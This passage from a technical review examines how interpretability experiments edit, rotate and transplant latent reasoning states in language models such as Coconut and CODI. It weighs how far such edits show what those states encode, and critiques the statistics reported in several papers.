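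A latent thought can also enter a sum before the first layer. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector p to every input vector, so its first layer works on z + p. Scaling the thought gives c·z + p = c·(z + p/c), which means that a longer thought weakens the information about position. Even turning z without changing its length can change the length of the sum, because

‖z + p‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖p‖² + 2 z·p

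and the last term depends on direction. Llama and Qwen models avoid this because they encode position by rotating queries and keys inside attention. Li and colleagues ran Coconut and CODI on all three kinds of base model, so the same edit could disturb position information in their GPT-2 versions and leave it alone in the others. In CODI, keeping a state's length before the small network that processes it does not guarantee the same length after it.

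### Rotating instead of adding

The case for preserving length comes mostly from work on steering, which pushes hidden states toward a direction associated with some concept or behaviour. The simplest method adds a fixed multiple of that direction. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, object that hidden states get much longer from layer to layer, so an addition that overwhelms an early state may hardly affect a late one. Rotating a state by a given angle changes its direction by the same amount whatever its length.

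Their method rotates states within a fixed plane. Let b1 and b2 be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the plane, and split the state into its coordinates c1 = b1·h and c2 = b2·h and a remainder h_Q outside the plane. Rotating by an angle φ gives

h′ = h_Q + (c1 cos φ − c2 sin φ) b1 + (c1 sin φ + c2 cos φ) b2

or, as a matrix applied to h,

R = I − (b1 b1ᵀ + b2 b2ᵀ) + [b1 b2] R_φ [b1 b2]ᵀ

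where R_φ is the ordinary two-dimensional rotation matrix. The three parts of h′ are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up. The sine and cosine terms cancel to leave ‖h_Q‖² + c1² + c2², which is ‖h‖².

Slerp also rotates the state, but in a plane that contains the state and differs for every state. Vu and Nguyen use one plane for all states. They take b1 from the average difference between two groups of texts and b2 from the main way that difference varies across layers. If little of a state lies in this plane, even a half turn hardly moves it. Nguyen and colleagues criticise the method because a fixed plane may not let a state get as close to the target direction as the experimenter wants.

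Vu and Nguyen tested target angles every 10° around the full circle. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters wrote coherent text at every angle. Two models with 3 billion parameters often became incoherent over a wide range of angles, and sometimes switched language. Rotating only the states that already leaned toward b1 kept perplexity close to normal. All these rotations preserve length, so preserving length was evidently not enough to keep the small models coherent.

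Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, give a different diagnosis. They argue that Vu and Nguyen's fast implementation, which rotates to a chosen angle θ instead of by a chosen amount, fails to preserve length after all. With h_P for the part of the state inside the plane, the implementation computes

h′ = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖ (cos θ · b1 + sin θ · b2)

They set θ to 0, show that h′ differs from h, and conclude that the lengths differ. That doesn't follow. An angle of 0 moves the part of the state inside the plane onto the b1 axis. This usually changes the state, but that part keeps its length and stays at right angles to the rest, so by Pythagoras the total length is the same.

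Their own method works much better on small models. It rotates the state by a chosen angle, and only in layers where the average states of the two groups point in opposite directions along b1. Perplexity stayed below their limit of 2.0 at every angle in all eight models. On Qwen2.5-3B, 2.4% of four-word sequences were repeated, compared with 27.3% for the older method. At each method's most effective angle, the model solved 88% of a small set of GSM8K problems with the new method, the same as without steering, and none with the older one. Both methods preserve length, so the improvement must come from the choice of layers or the different rotation rule.

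### What direction and length each contribute

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, by Georgii Aparin and Tatiana Gaintseva, tests the assumption behind length-preserving edits that a state's direction carries its content and its length doesn't. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. For each model and dataset, they trained three linear probes to recognise the concept: one on the full hidden state, one on the state scaled to length 1, and one on the length alone.

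Removing the length changed probe accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. The length-only probes scored between 45% and 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On movie-review sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, accuracy was 92.5% with the length and 92.4% without it, while the length-only probe scored 53.4%. This is good evidence that length carries little information about broad concepts like these, though nobody has shown the same for an intermediate value in a latent thought.

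Length still affected how well the edited models worked. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every state at one layer to a set cosine similarity with the concept direction, then multiplied its length by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. The table shows perplexity on ordinary text as a multiple of the unedited model's.

| Cosine similarity after the edit | Length × 0.9 | × 1.0 | × 1.1 | × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
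| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

For strong edits, a slightly longer state was clearly better than one of the original length. The effect on the concept was small, at most 2.5 points on the task measures. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state leaves more capacity for information other than the concept. But normalisation gives the next block the same input at all four lengths, so the benefit has to arise when the model adds the block's output back to the state. Perhaps later layers produce poor outputs from a heavily edited state, and a longer state limits how far those outputs can change its direction.

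A model whose perplexity has risen 83-fold is unusable, so the large differences occur where the edit has already failed. The edits to latent thoughts in the previous section were much gentler. A 9° turn from a right angle gives a cosine similarity of 0.16, and length hardly matters in that range of the table. The comparison is loose, because Aparin and Gaintseva edited every token rather than a single latent thought.

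Aparin and Gaintseva's most useful comparison here is between two methods that preserve length exactly. One adds a fixed multiple of the concept direction to every state and then restores the original length. The other rotates every state toward the concept direction by a fixed angle. They tuned both methods to give the same average cosine similarity, and at high strengths the fixed rotation raised perplexity far more. Restoring the length after adding made little difference compared with leaving the length changed.

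The reason is probably how the turning is distributed among states. In an exaggerated case where the added vector is as long as the state, addition halves the angle to the target, so a state at 90° moves to 45° and a state at 30° moves to 15°. A fixed rotation of 45° does the same to the state at 90°, but it takes the state at 30° all the way to the target, which erases everything else in it. The slerp edit of Chang and colleagues avoids this because it turns each latent thought by a tenth of its angle to the anchor.

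### Limiting side effects with real activations

If length doesn't determine how much damage an edit does, the direction of the move might. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the side effects of moving a state from h to x as

J(x) = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ = average of r rᵀ over real activations r

The matrix Σ is the uncentered covariance of the activations. It makes J larger for moves along directions in which real activations tend to be large. The method, COAST, searches for the state with the smallest J among those that have the original length and a chosen cosine similarity with the target.

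On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the correlation between average J and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the weighting is right, because stronger edits probably raise J and lower accuracy together. COAST's better steering success than slerp, while preserving the model's performance, is stronger evidence for the weighting.

Aparin and Gaintseva found a similar pattern by moving states sideways, keeping both their length and their cosine similarity with the concept direction. Perplexity rose by about 22% for sideways turns of 0.2 radians, or 11°. Turns along the directions of greatest variation did more harm, raising it by 32% to 43%, while random turns raised it by 15% to 21%. (These breakdowns rest on only two combinations of model and dataset each.)

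An edit with a small side effect can still produce an unrealistic state. Suppose real states vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along another. By Nguyen and colleagues' measure, a move of 2 scores 9 · 4 = 36 along the first axis and 4 along the second. Yet the first move is only two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is ordinary, while the second is two standard deviations. An edit chosen to disturb other features as little as possible may therefore move the state in a direction in which real states vary little.

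### The right length in the wrong place

Vectors of a given length form the surface of a sphere. If real latent thoughts all lie within 20° of one central direction, they fall in a patch that covers 3% of the surface in three dimensions but less than one part in 10^1,900 in 4,096 dimensions. Almost every vector of the right length would then be off-distribution.

A small turn moves a state only a short way across the sphere, but whether the state leaves the patch depends on the patch's size and shape. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that CODI's latent thoughts converge to two clusters and move between them before the answer, while Coconut's stay more spread out. If the clusters were 60° apart, a slerp halfway between a state in one and a state in the other would land about 30° from both, in a region where real thoughts may never occur, even though both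 endpoints of the arc are real states. A slerp with α = 0.1 would move the state only about 6°.

Matching other properties as well as length helps, but may not be enough. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial states built from directions that a separate network had learned to find in real states. The artificial states behaved more like real ones when the researchers copied the statistics and geometry of real combinations. But they still lacked the plateaus that surround real states, where small changes barely affect the output.

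### When does an unrealistic state matter?

Unrealistic states are common in published experiments. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three popular kinds of intervention in language models in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In each, the edited states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other. Even combining two real states can produce an unrealistic one. If real states fill a disc of radius r, then taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre.

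Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless when it does not affect the later computation. If a layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v does not change the layer's output, however unnatural h + v is. The same is true of some changes to a layer whose output depends only on the sign of some quantity. Moving that quantity from 2 to 5 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output will be the same.

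The dangerous case is a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs but becomes active after an edit. Grant and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network. It takes four numbers, passes them to three units that output zero unless their input is positive, and adds up the outputs. A positive total means class A, and zero means class B. The units compute

u1 = max(0, 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)

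u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

Real states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate u1 and u2 respectively. Real states of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate nothing. No real state activates u3. The mean of class A minus the mean of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A, as intended. But u1 and u2 are both zero, so the total of 0.5 comes entirely from u3.

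Restoring the length doesn't fix this. The edit increases the state's length from 1 to 1.32. Scaling the edited state back to length 1 gives (0.38, 0.38, 0.76, −0.38), and the network still outputs A with u3 as the only active unit. So a norm-preserving edit can produce the expected answer by a route the network never uses on real inputs.

Even with the hidden pathway, the experiment still supports the claim that an edit can make the network answer A, but not the claim that the network normally tells A from B along this direction. Grant and colleagues also show that an edit may seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In an extended version of the network, the edited state gives class A while a context value is below 0.75, then switches to a third class. Natural states don't produce that third class until the value reaches 1.

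### How to check an edited state

A latent thought should be compared with thoughts at the same step on other questions. Ordinary word embeddings are the wrong reference because, as *SkillMem* (2026) notes, last-layer states and input embeddings generally follow different distributions. A Coconut model has learned to take last-layer states as inputs, so a thought that lies far from every word embedding may be normal.

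Length is the easiest property to check. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured it at the last token of prompts in four models and found that the standard deviation within a layer was 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean. In such a model, an edited state 20% longer than average would be unusual. Aparin and Gaintseva found similar values for Llama and Qwen but 53% for Gemma. They also found that pooling all prompt tokens raised the figure above 100%, mainly because the first token has an extreme length in many models. Almost any length would therefore fall within a range taken from mixed positions.

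Angles are more informative. The experimenter can collect the second latent thought from, say, 1,000 questions and plot the angles between pairs. If the typical angle is 40°, a 9° turn is modest. The experimenter can then find the nearest real state to each edited one, leaving out the thought from the same question. Otherwise the nearest state will usually be the original, and the distance will only show the size of the edit. This distance needs a baseline, the distance from each unedited thought to its own nearest neighbour. In a more elaborate version, Dalili and colleagues score how well a set of stored examples supports a state, then report the share of real reference states with better support. An edited state near 100% is further from the stored examples than almost any real one.

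An edited state's distance from the nearest real state is a poor guide to whether the edit worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which edits had depended on them. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", this distance identified those edits worse than chance in every model. Edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to real states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's choice, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

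A test further along in the network worked better. Liu and Chen reran each edited example while holding later feed-forward units within the range seen in real runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 (chance is 0.5) when the planted pathway pushed single units outside their normal range. In the three larger models, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. First comparing whole patterns of activity with real ones helped in most of these cases, but not all.

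In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on units outside their normal range. This is reassuring about standard edits on simple tasks, but the test would have missed nearly all pathways made of unusual combinations. The test also needs many real runs that give the same answer, so it would suit latent reasoning on yes-or-no questions better than arithmetic with open-ended answers.

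The remaining check is how the model behaves on inputs unrelated to the concept being steered. Aparin and Gaintseva measured perplexity on encyclopedia text and accuracy on general-knowledge questions. For a latent reasoning model, an experimenter could apply the same turn while the model answers questions on another subject, and check whether the answers are still well formed and mostly correct. Dalili and colleagues found that several strong steering methods improved truthfulness scores but substantially lowered accuracy on general knowledge and GSM8K, a drop that testing only the target task would have missed.

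## What does transplanting a whole sequence into another input show?

In a transplant, the experimenter replaces all the latent thoughts a model produced for one question (the recipient) with those it produced for another (the donor). This avoids part of the trouble with edited vectors, because every state comes from a real run and only the combination of thoughts and question is unfamiliar. A transplant can also reveal more about content than a blank vector or a small turn can. If the model answers the recipient's question with a number that only the donor's thoughts could have supplied, those thoughts carried either that number or something the model needed to compute it.

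### How to carry it out

For a model with six latent thoughts, the steps are:

1. Choose pairs of questions, and work out in advance which answer each hypothesis predicts.
2. Run the donor's question and save its six thoughts.
3. Run the recipient's question normally and record the answer.
4. Run the recipient's question again, using the donor's thought at each latent position.
5. Close the latent mode, let the model answer, and sort the result into one of four classes: the recipient's original answer, the donor's answer, a predicted mixture of the two, or anything else.
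6. As a check, put a question's own saved thoughts back into a run on the same question. If the answer changes, the software has a fault.

An experimenter can transplant either the vectors that the model feeds back to itself or the keys and values that each layer caches for later positions. If only the fed-back vectors come from the donor, the layers at the latent positions still attend to the recipient's question and may recompute the recipient's intermediate values. Copying the donor's keys and values at every layer prevents this, but makes the run less like anything the model does on its own. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) makes this point about looped language models, which pass the text through the same layers several times. Giving an early loop the query vectors from a later loop at every layer produces a hybrid computation, not an ordinary early loop with a better starting point.

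### Which answer would mean what?

In the arithmetic task, the recipient (3, 7, 4) has s2 = 22 and the answer 39. If the donor is (5, 6, 9), its s2 is 5·6 + 1 = 31, and 31·9 + 1 = 280, so its answer is 30.

If the thoughts carry the donor's s2 and the recipient's question supplies x3, the model computes 31·4 + 1 = 125 and answers 25. If they carry the donor's final answer and the model copies it, the answer is 30. If the model ignores the transplant, it still answers 39. The table also gives predictions for thoughts that carry only one of the donor's inputs, and compares this donor with (5, 6, 4).

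| What the model takes from the transplant | Donor (5, 6, 9) | Donor (5, 6, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39 | 39 |
| x1 = 5 | 45 | 45 |
| x2 = 6 | 27 | 27 |
| s2 = 31 | 25 | 25 |
| x3 | 49 | 39 |
| The finished answer | 30 | 25 |

The donor (5, 6, 9) makes it possible to tell reasoning from copying because all six predictions differ. With (5, 6, 4), an answer of 25 could mean either that the model took over the intermediate value or that it copied the result.

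Even with the better donor, an answer of 30 has two possible explanations. The thoughts might contain the finished answer, or they might contain both s2 and x3, which the model then multiplies at the answer position. An answer of 25 is easier to interpret because it combines a number from each question.

Answers that no hypothesis predicts, such as 12, suggest that the transplant disrupted the run without transferring anything. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports a similar case in an ordinary transformer. The researchers copied hidden states from the end of a prompt with 64 observations into a prompt with only 8. In Llama-3.1-8B, this moved the recipient toward the donor by −0.02 to 0.05 of the natural difference between them, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yet copying the states at four positions erased about half of the recipient's own content. Someone who measured only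 the flip rate could mistake this for a successful transfer.

### An intermediate value or a copied answer?

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, turn this way of choosing pairs into a general test. They mostly study small networks whose separate modules exchange messages. One module tracks who holds each object, and another tracks where each person is. Suppose the recipient's world has Jeff holding the football in the room and Bill in the hospital, whereas the donor's world has Bill holding it in the kitchen. He and Wu replace the first module's message with the one from the donor's world, then ask the network where the football is. If it answers "room", the new message did not affect the answer. If it answers "kitchen", the message contained the donor's finished answer. If it answers "hospital", the message identified Bill as the holder, and the second module looked up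 where Bill is in the recipient's world.

He and Wu's most instructive comparison is between two models with the same architecture but different training data. Both answered at least 511 of 512 test questions correctly, and both failed when the channel was cut. When the donor's answer and the mixture were the same word, both models switched to that word every time. For pairs with three distinct predictions, one model gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other gave the mixture in all 512. Accuracy, removal and an ordinary transplant had not revealed this difference in how the models worked.

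The test also works reasonably well on a pretrained transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model wrote down a name and later had to look it up in a table of codes. When He and Wu transplanted the representation of the name, the number of mixed answers rose from 12 to 71 out of 128.

In the arithmetic task, Liang and Pan swapped states between inputs that shared x3, in pairs like (3, 7, 4) and (5, 6, 4). Their swap at the opening marker came closest to transplanting a whole sequence, because the model then computes all six thoughts from the new state. It gave the donor's answer in 90.1% of cases. Swapping the fifth thought did so in only 0.5%, although a linear probe could still read s2 there almost perfectly. Transplanting the whole sequence would also have replaced the copies of s2 in the first four thoughts.

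Another of Liang and Pan's experiments makes it unlikely that the 90.1% came from copied answers, which was possible because the pairs shared x3. They doubled one input (modulo 50) and then restored single states from the original run. Doubling x2 turns (3, 7, 4) into (3, 14, 4), which has s2 = 43 and the answer 23. Restoring the state at the first thought brought back the original answer in about 80% of cases. If the latent thoughts held the finished answer, restoring one should sometimes have brought back the original answer when x3 was doubled instead, but it never did. The early thoughts evidently carry s2, and the model does the last multiplication afterwards. A transplant from (5, 6, 9) into (3, 7, 4) should therefore give 25 in this model.

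### Did latent thoughts transfer a plan?

Chang and colleagues transplanted whole latent sequences between problems in their larger models, and did the same with written reasoning for comparison.

| What they transplanted | Flip rate | Log-probability shift | "Dir. %" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent thoughts | 2.5% | −0.05 | 48.3% |
| Written reasoning | 95.0% | −4.51 | 30.0% |

They conclude that latent thoughts transfer "reasoning plans" better than explicit text does, but the first two columns suggest the opposite. Latent thoughts from the wrong problem left 97.5% of answers unchanged and lowered the probability of the target answer by about 5%. The wrong written reasoning changed nearly every answer and cut that probability by a factor of about 90.

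The conclusion is based on the last column, whose heading presumably stands for "directional". Chang and colleagues don't define the heading, and write only that they examine whether the answer shifts toward the donor's.

The figures of 48.3% for latent thoughts and 30% for written reasoning may be the shares of changed answers that match the donor's. If so, the donor-match rate across all pairs is 0.025 · 0.483 = 1.2% for latent thoughts and 0.95 · 0.30 = 28.5% for written reasoning, which is more than twenty times as high. The 1.2% might still be a real effect, since a random wrong answer to an arithmetic problem would rarely equal the donor's number. But transfer in about one pair out of 80 is weak evidence that latent thoughts contain a plan.

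The figure may instead be the share of all pairs in which the donor's answer became more probable. A transplant with no systematic effect would then score about 50%, so 48.3% would be no evidence of transfer. On this reading, the 30.0% for written reasoning would be odd, because text that leads to the donor's answer should usually make that answer more probable.

The percentages can't be the share of all transplants that ended at the donor's answer. Only 2.5% of the answers changed, so nearly half the pairs would have had to share an answer before the transplant.

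The rounded percentages give a weak clue to the number of pairs. A share of 48.3% requires at least 29 cases (14 out of 29). If those cases are the changed answers, and they make up 2.5% of the total, there were about 1,140 pairs or more. If all four percentages are shares of the same set of pairs, the smallest set that fits is 120, with 3, 114, 58 and 36 pairs. Both sizes are possible, but neither estimate holds if the figures are averages over several models. With 120 pairs, the latent flip rate would be based on three answers.

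Under either definition, the results don't support the claim that latent thoughts transfer plans better than text.

### Wrong thoughts did less harm than none

Chang and colleagues do not discuss a more interesting result in their table. Removing all the latent thoughts changed 10.7% of answers, while replacing them with thoughts about another problem changed only 2.5%. If both figures cover the same model and questions, at least 8.2% of all answers changed when the thoughts were removed but not when they were replaced. These make up at least three-quarters of the answers that removal changed, and for them it hardly mattered which problem the thoughts were about.

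He and Wu found the reverse in two networks that had a second route between the modules. Blanking the main channel reduced the number of correct answers out of 512 by only 22 in one network and 6 in the other, but a transplant changed 76 and 134 answers, respectively, to the predicted mixture. We would expect this if the networks used the channel's content but could do without it. If Chang and colleagues' models had taken numbers from their thoughts in the same way, thoughts with the wrong numbers should have done more harm than missing thoughts.

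There are at least three possible reasons why they didn't. The thoughts may mainly supply something common to all problems, such as a signal that the answer comes next. Removing them may itself do harm, because the model has never had to answer so early. Or the latent positions may help with the recipient's question whatever vector they receive, since their layers can still attend to it. If Chang and colleagues transplanted only the fed-back vectors, as seems likely, the positions could still do this. Copying the keys and values at every layer as well would prevent it. If the flip rate then rose from 2.5% to about 10% or more, that would show the positions had been recovering the recipient's values from the question.

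A model that can solve the recipient's question directly may also do so whatever the transplanted thoughts contain. One remedy is to test only questions whose answers change when the thoughts are removed. Another is to hide the question, as Cywinski and colleagues did by averaging its activations over many versions of the problem. The thoughts then helped only if they had the right intermediate values. This is better evidence that latent thoughts carry usable numbers than Chang and colleagues' transplants, though it comes from a smaller model and simple templates.

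### Swaps between exam questions

Zhang and colleagues randomly swapped latent thoughts between questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. They did the same with written reasoning.

| Model | Coconut: accuracy | Coconut: answers changed | Written: accuracy | Written: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% |
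| Llama 2 7B | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% |

(The 75.2% for Llama 2 7B looks suspicious, since it is identical to Qwen's score and nearly twice what the same model gets with Coconut.)

Zhang and colleagues infer that the base model does the reasoning directly and that the latent thoughts influence it only weakly, if at all. That is a fair conclusion for these questions, but the team did not measure how often the recipient gave the donor's answer, which is particularly important with multiple-choice questions. If a model always adopted the donor's letter, and the correct letters were spread evenly over the four options, it would change 75% of its answers and its accuracy would fall to about 25%. The written results for Llama 2 and Falcon are very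 close to these figures, but they are equally close to what random guessing would produce. The donor-match rate would distinguish the two explanations, because it would be near 100% if the model adopted the donor's letter and near 25% if it guessed.

The Coconut columns are also consistent with some transfer, but not much. A donor's letter differs from the recipient's three times out of four, so 23.1% changed answers could mean that Falcon gave the donor's letter in up to 23.1 / 0.75 = 31% of cases. If those cases were spread evenly over the questions, accuracy would have dropped from 74.4% to about 59%, but it dropped only to 71.0%. Most of the changes probably affected questions that the model already answered wrongly or with low confidence.

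The bigger limitation, as with the tone edits, is that these models had learned to use latent thoughts only on logic puzzles. They had not been trained to store facts about law or chemistry in five latent vectors, and the base models could answer many of the questions from memory. The swaps show that latent thoughts learned on one task matter little on another, but they provide little evidence about a model that learned to do arithmetic with them.

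### Two runs of one question

Some experiments move states between two runs on the same question. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, by Houman Mehrafarin, Amit Parekh and Ioannis Konstas, takes the donor states from a run where an ordinary model writes out its reasoning on a GSM8K problem. In the recipient run, the model is prompted to give only the final number. The researchers copy one hidden state at a time, from any token of the written solution, to the last position of the recipient's prompt at the same layer. The model then generates freely for up to 400 tokens.

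Without a transplant, Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of the problems correctly from the direct-answer prompt, and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 19.8% correctly. At least one transplant led to the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems with Llama and 99.7% with Qwen. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that a single hidden state can contain enough information to solve the task, even when the written solution was wrong.

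Those near-perfect figures count a problem as solved if any one of many attempts succeeds. The experiment used about half of Llama's 32 layers, so a 100-token solution allows about 1,600 transplants. If each attempt independently had a 0.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. The average success rate of a single transplant is more informative. It ranged from 18.2% to 32.7% across Llama's layers and from 24.4% to 35.3% across Qwen's. Qwen's worst layer was only about 5 points better than no transplant.

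The model's outputs after a transplant suggest a simpler explanation for much of the gain. Mehrafarin and colleagues sorted Llama's outputs by type and by the part of the written solution that the state came from. The table shows two of the types.

| Source of the state | Full written solution: share of outputs | Correct | Final number only: share of outputs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 21.9% | 67.1% | 32.9% | 9.1% |
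| Last quarter | 9.8% | 55.9% | 48.6% | 15.3% |

When the model received a state from the first quarter and answered with only a number, it was right 9.1% of the time, about the same as without a transplant. Most of the successes came from outputs in which the model wrote out its reasoning despite the prompt. The transplanted state may simply have switched the model from answering at once to working step by step, after which it solved the problem from the question itself.

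In one example, the task is to find how many days a bamboo plant takes to reach 600 inches if it is 20 feet tall and grows 30 inches a day. The original written solution didn't subtract the current height and gave 20 days. After Llama received the state for the word "find" from that solution, it converted 20 feet to 240 inches, subtracted this from 600 and got the correct answer, 12 days. The state may have held the idea of subtracting, but a fresh attempt could easily have produced the same result.

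When the transplanted states came from the last quarter, the bare-number answers were right 15.3% of the time, clearly more often than without a transplant. Late states may therefore carry some of the answer itself, though the comparison isn't exact because the two figures cover different mixes of problems.

Random vectors of the same length are not a sufficient control. As noted earlier, about a fifth of the successful transplants still worked with them, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the rest. But a random vector carries neither the solution nor the tendency to write out steps, so it can't show which of the two mattered. A state from a written solution to a different problem carries the tendency but not the solution. If it worked nearly as well as the original donor state, the transplants would mostly be changing how the model responds. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* uses this kind of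 control, comparing shuffled donors with donors from the same example on the same target answers.

Another disadvantage of using a donor run on the same question is that both runs have the same correct answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) avoids this by adding a misleading hint to the donor's prompt, for example that a professor thinks the answer is B. The researchers selected 40 exam questions on which such a hint made a reasoning model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted wrong answer. For each question, they chose a written chain that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the chain's first sentences into a run without the hint and sampled 100 continuations to measure how often the wrong answer came up. Because the recipient's prompt doesn't contain the hint, any extra preference for the hinted answer has to come through the transplanted sentences.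 The same design would suit latent thoughts, and researchers could use it without knowing which intermediate values those thoughts hold.

### Swapping right and wrong runs in ChronoVision

*ChronoVision* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind CODI) reports much larger effects from latent swaps. Its 9-billion-parameter model sees the first frame of a video and six later frames in shuffled order, and has to put those six in the correct order. While the model reasons in words, a small additional network predicts a sequence of visual features for the final frame. Shen and colleagues swapped this sequence between runs that ended in correct and incorrect orders. Inserting a sequence from an incorrect run lowered the probability of the correct order by 0.44 on average, and inserting one from a correct run raised it by 0.28.

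Any disturbance could have caused the fall of 0.44. The rise of 0.28 is better evidence of transfer, because there are 720 possible orders and damage alone should rarely favour the right one. Shen and colleagues take the two results together as strong evidence that the latent sequence guides the model's reasoning.

However, it is unclear how the swap could have affected the answer. The additional network runs alongside the part of the model that produces text, and the published design has no path from its prediction back into that part, so replacing the prediction alone should have no effect. The experimenters may have replaced the hidden states that the network uses to make its prediction, which the rest of the model also uses. In that case, the result shows that those hidden states matter but does not show that the predicted image does.

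Shen and colleagues also do not report whether the recipient switched to the donor's particular wrong order. There are 719 possible wrong orders, so even a modest rate of matches with the donor would be hard to explain by chance, and it would be far more convincing than a fall in the probability of the correct order.

### Matching the donor to the recipient

Many transplants between random pairs are uninformative, because the donor and recipient may have the same answer or lead to the same prediction. In the arithmetic task, if x3 is 25, the final answer is 1 when s2 is even and 26 when it is odd, so half of all possible values of s2 leave the recipient's answer unchanged. Liang and Pan prove that if d is the greatest common divisor of x3 and 50, exactly d values of s2 lead to each possible answer. For example, d is 2 when x3 is 4, but when x3 is 3, d is 1 and every change in s2 changes the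 answer. An experimenter should prefer recipients with d = 1 and drop any pair whose predictions coincide, but should do both before looking at the model's answers.

The thoughts also have to play the same role in both runs. In Liang and Pan's three-step version of the task, the first intermediate value becomes readable early in the latent sequence and the next one only near the closing marker. With four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate values are readable. Transplanting thoughts from a three-step problem into a five-step problem might therefore put the donor's second result where the recipient's fourth would normally be. If the answer doesn't change, this mismatch may be the reason, even if the model relies heavily on its thoughts.

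Copying the donor's cache also causes a problem when the two questions differ in length. Llama and Qwen models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position. If the donor's question has 60 tokens and the recipient's has 45, the copied keys will have the rotations for positions 15 later than their new ones. Transplanting the fed-back vectors avoids this because the model computes new keys for them, but the latent positions can then attend to the recipient's question. The simplest way to copy the cache without this error is to use questions of equal length.

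Templates solve most of these difficulties for word problems. In the earlier problem, a man draws 5 pails of water in the morning and 6 in the afternoon, each holding 5 litres, so the intermediate value is 11 pails and the answer is 55. The donor can be the same text with 4 pails, 3 pails and 8 litres, which gives 7 pails and an answer of 56. A model that takes only the number of pails from the transplant should answer 7·5 = 35, and one that takes only the size of the pails should answer 11·8 = 88.

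With flip rates as low as 2.5%, it would also help to measure the change in log-probability for each predicted answer and for a number that no hypothesis predicts, such as 45. If the log-probability of 35 rises much more than those of 56, 88 and 45, the donor's 7 pails have influenced the computation, even if the model still answers 55.

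## Why can a state that matters show no effect when it is changed?

An edit that leaves the answer unchanged gives a null result. This can happen because the model doesn't use the state or, in a false null, because the model does use it but reaches the same answer in another way after the edit.

### Two copies of the same value

In the earlier example of redundant copies, thoughts 2 and 4 held the same value. If that value is s2 = 22 on the input (3, 7, 4), blanking out either thought alone leaves the answer at 39, but blanking out both makes the answer wrong.

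The result reverses if we start with both thoughts blank. Putting 22 back into either one then restores the answer of 39, so each thought looks sufficient.

Heimersheim and Nanda call damaging a good run "noising" and repairing a damaged run "denoising". They compare redundant copies to an OR gate, a circuit that turns on if either input is on, whereas an AND gate needs both. A model would resemble an AND gate if it stored the tens digit of 22 in thought 2 and the units digit in thought 4.

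| Arrangement | Damage one thought in a good run | Restore one thought in a damaged run |
|---|---|---|
| Either thought is enough (OR) | Answer survives | Answer returns |
| Both thoughts are needed (AND) | Answer breaks | Answer stays wrong |

Noising one state at a time therefore misses redundant copies, while denoising one at a time misses states that work only together. In the OR case, blanking thought 2 in the good run and restoring thought 4 in the damaged run produce the same pair of states, with thought 2 blank and thought 4 holding 22. The model answers 39 both times, but an experimenter would report no effect for thought 2 and full recovery for thought 4, only because the two edits started from different runs.

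### Values that the model works out again

A later state can also recreate a lost value from the question. For example, a model can continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 even if someone replaces the 6 with a 0, because the other numbers still show the pattern.

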